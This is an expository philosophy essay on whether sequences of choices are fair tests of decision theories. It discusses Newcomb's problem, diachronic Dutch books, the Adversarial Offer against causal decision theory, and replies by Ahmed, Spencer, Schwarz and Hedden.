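# Whether decision theories should be tested on sequences of choices

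## Choices in sequence and what they might show

Decision theory studies how a person ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. Most of its theories concern a single choice at one moment. But the merit of a choice often depends on later ones. Whether starting a degree is a good idea, for example, depends on whether the person later decides to finish it. A sequential case is a scenario in which one agent makes two or more choices at different times, and the outcome depends on all of them.

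Some well-known objections to theories of rational choice use cases in which an agent makes a sequence of choices. Typically she follows the theory at every step and still ends up worse off than she needed to be, sometimes with a loss she could have foreseen from the start. Critics count this against the theory, but whether they should is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes sequences of choices as a new way to "test" theories of rational preference, and the quotation marks are in the original. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) use such a case against causal decision theory, a leading theory, but even they urge caution and call for more research on what can be concluded from scenarios with several decisions.

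### Two theories of a single choice

Under both of the theories that come up most often in this dispute, an agent gives each possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome (the outcome's utility). For each option, the agent multiplies each utility by a probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. The theories differ on which probability to use.

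The probability used to evaluate an act should take some account of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He forgets that studying makes passing more likely.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) corrects him by asking how likely each result is, given that he does the act. In Richard Jeffrey's version of 1965, as Armendt sets it out, the value of an act A is

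V(A) = Σ P(Cᵢ | A) × V(A & Cᵢ)

where the Cᵢ are the possible consequences and P(Cᵢ | A) is the agent's probability for a consequence given the act. Passing is more probable given studying, so studying wins, provided the student cares enough about passing.

The trouble is that a conditional probability registers evidence of any sort, whether or not there is any influence behind it. Toss a coin of unknown bias and get heads: the next toss is now more likely to land heads, though the first toss did nothing to bring that about. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that only influence should matter. David Lewis's version of 1981 sorts the possibilities into hypotheses Kᵢ, each a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does now. The student's hypotheses might be "I pass only if I study", "I pass either way" and "I fail either way". He cannot affect which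 of them is true, so he weights each by its plain probability:

U(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × U(Kᵢ & A)

Studying ranks higher here too, if the hypothesis that he passes only by studying is probable enough. The two formulas agree on nearly all everyday choices.

They disagree about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already forecast her choice and put the million in box B if and only if it predicted she would take only that box. She knows all of this.

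| | Million in box B | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make, and let dollars stand in for utility. Under the EDT formula, taking box B alone is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both boxes is worth 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. So the evidential decision theorist takes only box B, and she would do the same with any predictor more than 50.05 per cent accurate.

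A causal decision theorist reasons that the money is either already in box B or it isn't. If her probability that it is there is q, taking box B alone has an expected value of $1,000,000 × q. Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever q is, so she takes both.

The main argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem is that people who do so tend to leave richer. Causal decision theorists usually reply that this odd problem rewards irrationality, since even the one-boxer would have had another $1,000 if she had taken both boxes. Some concede that it is rational for a person who expects to meet the predictor to cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition will lead the predictor to make a favourable forecast, but they still consider the resulting act irrational.

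That concession turns Newcomb's problem into a sequential case. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, before the predictor has examined the agent, CDT recommends committing to one box, even if she has to pay to do so. After the examination, it recommends taking both. The agent wants money throughout, but she can influence less of the outcome once she has been examined.

### Plans, trees and Ulysses

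Theorists draw decision trees to keep track of the order of choices. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes the usual notation, in which a square marks a choice point, where the agent decides, and a circle marks a point where chance determines what happens next. Branches connect each point to the next, and every path ends in an outcome. A plan specifies what to do at every choice point the agent might reach. It amounts to a single path through the tree unless chance plays a part, in which case the plan has to be conditional, such as taking the bus if it rains and walking otherwise.

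One could turn any decision tree into an ordinary table by giving each plan its own row, and then choose the best row. Much of the dispute is about whether this is legitimate. The agent can simply carry out an option in an ordinary table, but the later parts of a plan are up to her later self, who may see things differently.

The stock example is Ulysses, who has to sail past the Sirens on his way home. Their song makes every sailor who hears it want to steer for the rocks. He can sail unbound, in which case he will have a second choice to make when he hears the song, or he can have his crew tie him to the mast, in which case he will have no further choice. With some numbers for illustration, measuring how good each outcome looks to him before he sets out:

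| Plan | Outcome | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Sail unbound, then keep course | Home, with his dignity | 10 |
| Have the crew tie him to the mast | Home, somewhat humiliated | 7 |
| Sail unbound, then steer for the rocks | Shipwreck | 0 |

An agent is dynamically consistent if the choices she judges best when she comes to make them agree with the plan she judged best beforehand. Ulysses lacks this consistency because he thinks beforehand that it is best to sail unbound and keep course, but will think it best to steer for the rocks when he hears the song. Lotito sets aside changes of plan that come from new information or from an involuntary slip, so someone who cancels a picnic because of a storm warning is still consistent.

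There are three standard accounts of how an agent in this position might choose. A naive chooser follows the plan that now looks best, without asking whether he will later keep to it. A naive Ulysses sails unbound, aiming for the 10 in the table. Then he hears the song, steers for the rocks and gets 0. The economist Robert Strotz described this pattern in 1956, using the example of a consumer who keeps revising his spending plan.

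A sophisticated chooser predicts his later choices and picks the best present act given them, working backwards from the end of the tree. Ulysses knows that if he sails unbound, he will steer for the rocks at the second choice point. Sailing unbound is therefore worth 0 to him, not the 10 he would get by keeping course. Being tied to the mast is worth 7, so he has the crew tie him up. Even if he gave himself a probability p of keeping course, sailing unbound would be worth 10p, so the mast would still be the better choice for any p below 0.7. Binding means making it impossible to depart later from a plan, or attaching a penalty to doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a worker who signs up for automatic pension deposits that she cannot withdraw without a penalty.

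A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out, even when a later choice considered on its own would give them reason to depart from it. Resolute Ulysses sails unbound, hears the song, keeps course and gets a payoff of 10.

Resoluteness does by far the best on these figures, but it is doubtful whether Ulysses can be resolute. Lotito applies resolute choice to a closely related problem, the economist Peter Hammond's potential addict, who would like to try a drug and then stop but will not want to stop once he has started. Lotito's resolute agent takes the drug and stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory denies that resolute choice is meant for Ulysses, because the song changes what he wants. It also questions what choosing against one's preferences for the sake of an earlier plan could amount to. If the agent cares about keeping to her plans, that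 concern is already part of her preferences, and if she doesn't, it is hard to see what would move her. Several philosophers have instead built theories of rationality on the view that adopting a plan can itself make it rational to carry it out.

Another difficulty is that the numbers represent only Ulysses's preferences before he sails. Once he hears the song he ranks the outcomes differently, and it isn't obvious why the earlier ranking should take precedence. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) makes this point with a more everyday example. At the start of a coffee break, a viewer prefers watching one episode of a television show to watching none, and watching none to watching two. After the first episode, she prefers watching a second to stopping. Later she returns to her original ranking. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would watch a second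 episode, so she doesn't watch any.

If an agent's preferences set the standard by which her choices succeed or fail, that standard changes when her preferences do. Halfway through the break, she prefers to watch both episodes, so resisting temptation is no longer her best strategy. Since no single plan is best for her at all times, she can't simply complain that she sat through a dull coffee break for something a little resolve would have given her without it. A weaker complaint still seems sound, which is that she gets no episodes even though she prefers one to none at every moment in the story. Many sequential cases are designed to support this second sort of complaint, that the outcome is worse than an available alternative by every standard the agent ever holds.

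### Losing money for certain

That complaint is easier to state with money, since most people keep wanting it from one day to the next. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose her money whatever happens. In a diachronic Dutch book, she is offered the bets at different times and accepts each in turn. Talbott's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (2008) works through an example in which three wagers cost the bettor two cents on every possible outcome. It is diachronic because nobody could place the third wager at the same time as the other two.

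David Lewis devised the best-known construction, which Paul Teller first reported in 1973. It concerns how people should change their beliefs. In a simple example, Rosa wakes up thinking that there is a 50 per cent chance of clouds by noon and that, if clouds come, there is an 80 per cent chance of rain by evening. But she has a habit of becoming more optimistic, so if she does see clouds, she will put the chance of rain at only 60 per cent. A bookmaker who knows this sells her three tickets at breakfast, each at a fair price by her own probabilities.

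- For 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if there are clouds at noon and rain by evening.
- For 40 cents, a ticket that pays 80 cents if there are no clouds.
- For 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if there are clouds.

She has spent 90 cents. If noon is clear, she collects 80 cents and is 10 cents down. If noon is cloudy, she collects 20 cents, and the bookmaker then offers her 60 cents for the ticket on clouds and rain. She now thinks rain has a 60 per cent chance, so she considers the price fair and sells. She has then received 80 cents in all and is again 10 cents down. The bookmaker knew no more about the weather than she did. In the morning she had valued a bet on rain at 80 cents if the clouds came, and at noon he bought it from her for 60 cents.

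Rosa would have been safe if she had planned to move to 80 per cent on seeing the clouds, which was the probability she already gave supposing there were clouds. Philosophers call this way of updating conditionalization, and they have often cited Lewis's construction to support it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the lost ten cents proves less than it first seems to. To price the third ticket, the bookmaker has to know at breakfast what Rosa will think at noon. If she cheered up without having planned or expected to, he could not guarantee a profit. So the argument counts, at most, against planning to update in this way. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, adds that the theorems also assume that the different things an agent might learn are mutually exclusive. Without that assumption, a bookmaker can sometimes guarantee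 a profit from people who do conditionalize.

Exposure to a sure loss is also not always foolish, since a small certain loss can be better than the risk of a large one. For this reason, many writers treat the loss as a symptom. They think Rosa's fault is a tension between how likely she now thinks rain is, given clouds, and how likely she now plans to think it is when the clouds arrive. She would have the same fault in a world without bookmakers. This reading seems more defensible, but its supporters then have to show that the tension is a fault.

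### Four different conclusions

Suppose an agent does badly in some sequence of choices. We could draw at least four conclusions from this, and writers on both sides move from one to another without distinguishing them.

1. Agents of a certain kind will lose in this case.
2. A theory, taken together with certain assumptions about later choices, has a defect.
3. One theory does better than another.
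4. A particular choice in the sequence was irrational.

Whether a certain kind of agent will lose is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Anyone with Rosa's probabilities and habit who trades at prices she thinks fair will have lost ten cents by evening. One can still contest the claim by denying that the case could arise. In the first reply that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider on behalf of CDT, its defender insists that nobody could predict the agent well enough to set the trap. In another, the defender grants that the trap is possible but calls it irrelevant, just as a car's performance under water is irrelevant to whether it is a good car. Here the defender accepts the arithmetic but denies that a loss shows a defect.

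To show that a loss reveals a defect, the critic needs a reason to think that the loss reflects badly on something, and then has to say on what. A loss in a sequential case always has several causes. Sophisticated Ulysses gets 7 where the tree contained a 10 because he chooses by his preferences at each moment, those preferences will flip, he foresees that he will act on the new ones, and he has no painless way of binding himself. Without any one of these, the shortfall may disappear, so the case is evidence against the combination, if it is evidence against anything. In the theory of risk, economists and philosophers have disagreed about which part of such a combination to blame. Hammond argued from sequential cases that only expected utility maximizers avoid defeating their own aims, and he assumed that agents choose in the sophisticated way. Mark Machina and Edward McClennen kept their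 rival theories and dropped the assumption.

To show that one theory does better than another, we need a case where it comes out ahead when both face the same problem, and the problem must not be rigged. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that for any two theories, one can invent a problem that pays people simply for using the second, so followers of the first doing worse in it is no reason to prefer the second. They propose looking instead for voluntary losses, where an agent gives up money although she could have kept what she had. Newcomb's problem involves no such loss for followers of CDT. The causal decision theorist leaves with $1,000 that she did not have before, and if she foresees that box B will be empty, she will refuse to pay more than $1,000 to play. Even a voluntary loss settles only the case in which it occurs, because the rival theory may lead to voluntary losses in other cases.

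It is hardest to show that a particular choice was irrational, because a sequence can go badly without containing a bad step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory says it is hard to deny that Ulysses chooses wisely when he has himself tied to the mast, but also reports the view that he is not a model of rationality over the voyage as a whole. These judgments can both be true. Naive Ulysses did make an identifiable mistake at the first choice point, because he already knew what the song would do to him and didn't take it into account. His choice would have been a mistake even if he had not been shipwrecked.

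Suppose Ulysses had good reason to think he was immune to the Sirens' song, sailed unbound, and discovered that he was wrong. A defender of resolute choice who was willing to extend it to this case would place the fault at the second choice point, when he turned the ship toward the rocks. Defenders of time-slice rationality, the view that what is rational at a time depends only on the agent's state at that time, would find no fault at either point. On their view, he acted sensibly on what he believed and wanted at the time, both when he set out and when he heard the song and turned the ship.

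## The view that sequences of choices are fair tests

People who think that sequences of choices are fair tests look for cases without the excuses available for Ulysses and Rosa. Ulysses is hard to judge because the song changes what he wants, so anyone who dislikes a verdict on his voyage can blame that change. Rosa lost her ten cents through a habit of cheering up, which no theory of choice recommended.

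Defenders of this view favour cases in which the agent wants money, and wants it just as much at the last choice as at the first. She knows the rules from the start, including which offers will come and when, and she can refuse them all and leave with what she brought. If she follows a theory at every step and still ends up poorer, the theory seems the obvious thing to blame. Spencer makes this complaint precise in *An argument against causal decision theory*. He calls an agent diachronically exploited if she could have taken a series of options that she knew would bring her a certain sum, but took a series that she knew would bring her less. An agent who loses money only through bad luck doesn't meet this definition, because it concerns what she knew when she chose.

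The freedom to refuse matters because it makes any loss voluntary. In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists can say that the predictor left them less money to win, but they can't say that when they hand over money they could have kept. Gallow, writing as a causal decision theorist in *Escaping the Cycle*, admits that this excuse is unavailable in one of his own cases, where people who follow the theory pay $60 for a swap they could have had for nothing.

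There is also a practical reason to look for voluntary losses. Hardly anyone expects to meet Newcomb's predictor, so a person could think that taking both boxes is a mistake and still follow CDT, because the mistake will never cost her any money. But if followers of CDT would give their money to someone else in some situation, that person has a reason to create it. Oesterheld and Conitzer set out to construct such a situation.

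### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers a buyer two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75 per cent likely to be right, and he has no coin or other device that would let him choose unpredictably.

| Seller's prediction | In B1 | In B2 |
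|---|---|---|
| He buys B1 | $0 | $3 |
| He buys B2 | $3 | $0 |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

At least one box always holds $3, which makes $1 look like a good price. But a buyer who takes a box will usually find it empty. Suppose he buys B1. There is a 75 per cent chance that the seller foresaw this and put nothing in it, and a 25 per cent chance that she got it wrong and it holds $3. His expected result is

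0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

and the sum is the same for B2. If he buys nothing, he neither gains nor loses. EDT uses exactly these probabilities, so an evidential decision theorist keeps his dollar.

A causal decision theorist, as in Newcomb's problem, uses the probability he gave to money being in a box before taking his own choice into account. Let p₁ be his probability that the seller predicted he would buy B1, p₂ his probability that she predicted B2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted neither. These add up to 1. There is money in B1 unless she predicted B1, so his probability for money in B1 is p₀ + p₂. For B2 it is p₀ + p₁. Adding the two gives

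(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

which is at least 1. Two numbers that add up to at least 1 can't both be less than a half. So there is always at least one box that he thinks is as likely as not to hold the money, and by his reckoning buying that box is worth at least

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

He therefore buys a box, whatever he believes about the prediction. If he is certain that the seller predicted he would buy one, and thinks B1 and B2 were equally likely predictions, he expects to gain 50 cents from either box. If he is 80 per cent sure that she predicted B1 and gives the other 20 per cent to B2, he expects to gain $1.40 from B2. If he is certain that she predicted he would refuse, he expects to gain $2 from either box.

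The buyer knows the rules, so once he has paid, he treats his purchase as evidence about what is in the box. He then thinks the box has a 75 per cent chance of being empty, which makes it worth 75 cents, and he paid a dollar for it. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that he could have predicted before paying that he would regret the purchase.

The seller only has to predict the buyer's choice better than chance, which is 50 per cent because he will take one of two boxes. Suppose she is right 55 per cent of the time and puts $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The causal decision theorist still expects a profit of at least 5 cents (0.5 × $2.10 − $1), and the seller expects to make 5.5 cents from him ($1 − 0.45 × $2.10). In general, if her accuracy is ½ + ε, any sum between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) will work.

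This is a fairly strong answer to the defender who insists that nobody could predict him well enough to set the trap, since he would need to be completely unpredictable to be safe, and most people aren't. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the offer to rock-paper-scissors and mention an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. Tossing a coin might protect some buyers, though the seller could adapt the offer to penalize this.

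### Paying to avoid one's own choice

So far the buyer loses only on average. The obvious way for the seller to make the loss certain is to let him cancel his purchase for a small fee once he regrets it, leaving him with no box and a little less money. But a buyer who knows the rules may foresee that he would cancel and only lose the fee, so he may not buy a box at all. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this problem by putting the extra offer first.

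The buyer knows that he will face the Adversarial Offer on Tuesday and that the seller made her prediction on Sunday. On Monday she offers to call off the sale if he pays her 20 cents. She doesn't try to predict whether he will pay, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

| What the buyer does | Result |
|---|---|
| Pays on Monday | Loses $0.20 for certain |
| Refuses on Monday, buys a box on Tuesday | 75% chance of losing $1, 25% chance of gaining $2 |
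| Refuses on both days | $0 for certain |

A buyer who follows CDT works backwards, as sophisticated Ulysses does. He knows that he will buy a box if Tuesday's sale goes ahead, though he may not know which one. On Monday he isn't deciding about that purchase, so he estimates its outcome as he would any other event, using all the evidence he has. Whichever box he buys has only a 25 per cent chance of holding $3, so he expects to lose 25 cents on Tuesday. He therefore pays 20 cents on Monday to avoid that larger loss.

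He has now lost money whatever the boxes contain, and he would have lost nothing by refusing on both days. His aims never changed and the seller never surprised him. An evidential decision theorist in his place would also look ahead, see that he wouldn't buy a box on Tuesday, and keep his 20 cents.

The buyer who pays never makes the purchase he is paying to avoid, and this affects which of his choices we should criticise. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that he would pay even if he followed EDT on Monday, as long as he knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday. A seller who expects him to buy a box hopes he will refuse her Monday offer, since she stands to make 25 cents from the sale and only 20 from calling it off. So the payment looks like a sensible response to a bad prospect, and the prospect is bad because he will buy a box if he gets the chance.

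Schwarz, who defends CDT, agrees with that much. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, he says it seems fine to pay the 20 cents if you know that you are inclined to buy one of the boxes. He also sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is the right choice, and he argues that the best version of CDT does not recommend it, given how an agent's beliefs shift while she deliberates.

### What the sequence adds

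In the single Adversarial Offer, the critic says that the buyer expects to lose 25 cents. That figure comes from the evidential method of calculating expectations. By the causal method, the buyer expects to gain at least 50 cents. The two theories disagree about which method is right, so a causal decision theorist can complain that the critic has judged his choice by the rival theory's method. This complaint doesn't apply to Monday's offer, because losing 20 cents for certain is worse than losing nothing for certain, however one calculates expectations.

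If the seller were a perfect predictor, a single choice would be enough to make the buyer lose his dollar every time, but the critic would have to assume that somebody can predict without error. The Monday offer makes a loss certain even if the seller is wrong one time in four.

That certainty requires the critic to assume that the buyer will still follow CDT on Tuesday, that he knows this on Monday, and that he can't bind himself to refuse both boxes. If he could, he would have no reason to pay. The single offer needs none of these assumptions, so it would still count against CDT if sequences of choices turned out to prove nothing. The single offer also rules out an easy repair, which is to have the buyer judge his whole plan on Monday. He would then see that refusing twice is better than paying, and would keep his 20 cents. But this doesn't help a buyer who is offered the boxes without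 a chance to plan beforehand.

The single offer shows that the two theories calculate differently, and also that buyers who follow CDT lose money on average. If a thousand of them buy a box each, the seller takes in $1,000 and about 250 of them find $3, so she pays out around $750. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still say that the average result for buyers like him is a poor guide to what he should do about a box that is already full or already empty.

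The causal decision theorist can also object that the evidential decision theorist passed up a likely profit by walking away. The seller probably foresaw this, so each box probably held $3, and the evidential decision theorist could have bought either for $1. Causalists usually make the same complaint about people who take one box in Newcomb's problem, and someone who found it convincing there has some reason to find it convincing here. But the causal decision theorist still gains $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, whereas here he loses money on average.

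### Ahmed's diagnosis

Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, argues that losses of this sort come from a central feature of CDT, and concludes that CDT is wrong. When a causal decision theorist evaluates an option, she ignores anything it is evidence for but would not cause. Once she has chosen, however, her choice is evidence like any other fact, and it bears on what she should do next. So there are sequences of choices in which she is sure to lose. Ahmed attributes the problem to the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering, from which they can't see, or may ignore, connections that are plain to any observer.

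The buyer in the Adversarial Offer fits this description. On Monday he judges Tuesday's purchase as an observer would, and concludes that the box will probably be empty. On Tuesday, as the person making the purchase, he expects a profit.

Spencer gives a clearer illustration, in a discussion that draws heavily on Ahmed's manuscript. He calls the case Ahmed's Insurance because it is a variation on Ahmed's earlier puzzle, Newcomb Insurance. An agent faces a transparent box, which holds $10, and an opaque box. She can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. If a reliable predictor forecast that she would take only the opaque box, the opaque box holds $50. If he forecast that she would take both, it holds a debt of $50, which she must repay.

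Before she looks inside, she has to bet either that the predictor was right, which wins her $25 or loses her $75, or that he was wrong, which wins her $75 or loses her $25. She knows all of this from the start.

| Her two choices | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only, bets he was right | $75 | −$125 |
| Opaque box only, bets he was wrong | $25 | $25 |
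| Both boxes, bets he was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bets he was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

The predictor is right much more than 75 per cent of the time, so she should bet that he was right, whichever boxes she has taken. Causal and evidential decision theorists agree about this bet.

Now go back to the boxes. She knows how she will bet, so taking both boxes means losing $15, whatever the opaque box holds. Taking the opaque box alone will bring her either $75 or a loss of $125. Suppose that, before choosing, she thinks it equally likely that the opaque box holds money or a debt. Her causal estimate for taking it alone is then

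0.5 × $75 + 0.5 × (−$125) = −$25

which is worse than losing $15. So she takes both boxes, bets that the predictor was right, and loses $15 for certain. She could have taken the opaque box, bet the other way and gained $25 for certain.

When she bets, she treats taking both boxes as good evidence that the predictor expected it, though she gave that evidence no weight when she chose the boxes. An evidential decision theorist uses it both times. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, the evidential theorist values taking only the opaque box at 0.9 × $75 + 0.1 × (−$125), or $55, and takes only that box.

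This agent can't refuse to bet, but Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* contains a similar case in which she can. Schwarz calls it Psycho Insurance in *A dutch book against CDT?*. Pressing a button costs the agent $1 if a predictor forecast that she would press it, and pays her $1 if he forecast that she wouldn't. Afterwards she may bet on his accuracy, gaining 50 cents if he was right and losing $1.50 if he was wrong. If she presses and bets, she loses 50 cents whether or not he was right. If she does neither, she loses nothing.

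In both cases the result depends on what the agent believes when she makes the first choice. In Ahmed's Insurance she takes both boxes only if she gives the debt a probability above 0.45. In Psycho Insurance she presses only if she thinks it more likely than not that the predictor expected her to. Schwarz replies that a rational agent wouldn't finish deliberating with such beliefs. This reply is weaker against the Adversarial Offer, because the causal formula favours buying some box whatever probabilities the buyer starts with. That makes it the better test, though one can still ask whether the buyer should use those starting probabilities.

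Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* uses the same shift in how an agent treats evidence. In a well-known story, a man must either stay in Damascus or run, and Death is waiting for him where it has predicted he will go. While deciding, the man gives himself a 50 per cent chance of survival whichever he chooses. Demski lets him add a side bet to his choice, which costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if he lives. His causal estimate gives the bet an expected net gain of half a unit, so he takes it. Once he has acted, he treats his act as evidence of where Death is and sees no hope of surviving. He therefore accepts half a unit in return for a promise to pay 3 if he lives. The two payments of 3 cancel out, so he loses half a unit whether he lives or dies.

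Demski makes the second offer whether or not the man took the side bet, so he can't avoid it by turning down the first. The buyer of the boxes could avoid a cancellation fee in that way, which made the fee useless against him. Demski later replaced this argument with a revised one, and even in the original was unsure how much weight to give a Dutch book.

### When a certain loss counts against a theory

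Spencer rejects CDT, but he doesn't think exploitation is enough to refute it. In his view, the agent in Ahmed's Insurance may be perfectly rational at both steps and still lose $15. He relies instead on a different case and on what he calls the Guaranteed Principle. It says that a rational agent always prefers a decision in which she knows of an option that would bring her a certain sum to one in which she knows that every option would bring her a smaller sum. The rationale is that having more options can't hurt someone who is sure to choose well.

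His case begins with an agent who may take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two opaque boxes that hold $100 between them. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate her has put the whole $100 in one box if he expected her to take the other, and $50 in each if he expected her to take the envelope. Her causal estimates for the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one is $50 or more. If she follows CDT, she therefore never takes the envelope and nearly always opens an empty box.

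Suppose she can choose between a room where she will receive $35 and a room where she will face the envelope and the boxes. If she knows that she follows CDT, she expects to get almost nothing in the second room, so she takes the $35. Yet she could have entered the second room and taken $40.

Spencer criticises her for being someone who would leave the envelope in the other room, not for taking the $35, which makes sense given what she would do there. The Guaranteed Principle doesn't apply to people who expect to choose badly. Spencer's example is a man with a brain lesion that makes him pick the worst option, who is right to want fewer options. But if CDT is true, an agent who always follows it is perfectly rational, and she shouldn't need protection from her own choices.

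The same reasoning applies to the buyer on Monday. If he refuses to pay, he will be able to buy no box on Tuesday, which he knows would cost him nothing. If he pays, he loses 20 cents whatever happens. He should therefore refuse under the Guaranteed Principle. In Ahmed's Insurance, the principle doesn't settle what the agent should do, because taking both boxes doesn't commit her to losing $15. She could still bet that the predictor was wrong and perhaps win $135.

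If Spencer is right, only some sequential cases are fair tests, and a certain loss isn't what makes them fair. The buyer's payment counts against CDT because he pays to get rid of a choice in which he could have done himself no harm. Someone who thinks exploitation is always a sign of irrationality will want to count Ahmed's Insurance too, but then has to explain which of the agent's two choices was the mistake. Since everyone agrees about the bet, it would have to be her decision to take both boxes. The only thing wrong with that decision, if anything is, seems to be that she ignored evidence she couldn't influence, which a causal decision theorist will say she was right to do.

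### Cars under water

The defender who compares these cases to testing a car under water thinks CDT is not a theory for people whose choices someone else has already predicted. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that they have little to say to someone who holds this view, but they doubt that many decision theorists will want to hold it.

The Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal decision theorists use to show what is distinctive about their theory. It would be odd for them to rule out predictors in the Adversarial Offer after relying on one in Newcomb's problem. A defender of CDT could give up Newcomb's problem as well, but CDT and EDT agree about nearly all everyday choices, so he would lose much of the reason for preferring CDT.

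Oesterheld and Conitzer also say that, even if such cases were outside the scope of CDT, we would still want a theory that gave good advice to predictable agents. Their clearest example is a computer program that chooses without randomness. A seller with a copy of the code could predict perfectly which box the program would buy. They suggest that someone could, in principle, predict any deterministic physical agent in the same way, by copying it atom by atom. They are not satisfied with the reply that such a program can't be following CDT at all.

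This second argument proves less than the first. It shows that we need some theory for predictable agents, but not that CDT is the wrong theory for unpredictable ones. Still, a defender who limits CDT to unpredictable agents has to accept that it may not apply to ordinary people, who are predictable enough to lose at rock-paper-scissors.

### Whether Dutch books prove anything

Defenders of CDT could also deny that we can learn much from a Dutch book about whether someone is rational. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that CDT is a version of expected utility theory, and that some of the most influential arguments for expected utility theory rely on Dutch books.

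Suppose, for example, that someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance that it won't. She considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. She buys both for $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. Many philosophers conclude that her degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability, as expected utility theory assumes. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be strange to accept arguments of this kind in support of expected utility theory and then refuse to accept them beyond that.

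The reply works best against people who use Dutch books selectively. Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that one might accept expected utility theory for other reasons, and someone who does so can ignore Dutch books without being inconsistent.

A causal decision theorist could also try to distinguish the two kinds of book. The person with the rain tickets can see both bets at once and turn down the pair, whereas the buyer on Monday can't decide what he will do on Tuesday. If only losses at a single moment count, the Monday offer is no objection to CDT. The single Adversarial Offer takes place at one moment, but with a fallible seller the loss isn't certain. One choice would guarantee a loss only if the predictor were perfect, and the defender can again deny that such predictors exist. This position is consistent, but the distinction seems chosen to fit the cases.

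A more technical complaint is that the seller isn't a proper bookmaker. In a Dutch book, the bookmaker knows no more than the person she is betting against, but this seller has made a prediction that the buyer hasn't seen. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond by having a third party make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to the seller. As long as the seller never looks inside, she and the buyer have the same information about what the boxes contain.

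They take more seriously the objection that it is unfair to expect CDT to give consistent advice over time, because an agent has to see a decision differently once her situation has changed. They reply that nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. But they don't claim to have settled what sequences of choices can show, and they call for research on this question, though they see no clear way for it to justify paying the 20 cents. In their conclusion, they call the single Adversarial Offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT and say that its two-day version is one "to some extent".

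The word "orthodox" matters as well, because they don't think adopting EDT is the only way out. One alternative is for the buyer to stop relying on a single set of probabilities. Suppose he takes two estimates seriously. On the first, B1 has a 10 per cent chance of holding the money and B2 a 90 per cent chance, and on the second these figures are reversed. He then judges each option by the estimate on which it does worst. Each box has an expected value of 0.1 × $3 − $1 on its worst estimate, a loss of 70 cents, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, since doing so is worth $1,000 more on every estimate. The drawback of this rule is that he turns down both boxes while knowing that at least one of them has $3 in it, and some philosophers think a rational person faced with two such bets should always accept one.

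## The view that each choice must be judged on its own

The buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday would have kept them if he had refused on both days. But he could never make both refusals in a single choice. On Monday he can turn down only Monday's offer, and by Tuesday that offer has gone. Some philosophers think this defeats the test. On their view nobody chooses a sequence, so a bad sequence doesn't show that anybody chose badly. They think we have to judge each choice separately.

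### What a person can choose

Decision theorists have written a great deal about how to rank options but very little about what an option is. Hedden (2012) starts with this neglected question in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, and he later published its chapter on sequences as *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (2015). The question arises because the formula for expected utility gives a value to any statement. It gives a very high value to the statement that somebody discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago, but it would be absurd to advise anyone to make that statement true.

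Hedden's main example is a hiker who comes to a swollen creek. She is strong enough to wade across, and crossing would be the best thing she could do, but she seriously doubts that she would make it. Hedden denies that she ought to cross, because she couldn't use that advice, we wouldn't call her irrational for looking for a safer place, and we wouldn't expect her to wade in. He concludes that something is an option for her only if she can do it and believes that doing it is completely under her control.

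He adds that her options must depend only on what she now believes and wants. Otherwise a theory could imply that she ought to wade in and that her weaker double, who has exactly the same beliefs and desires, ought to go home. It would be very odd if they acted differently and both did as they ought.

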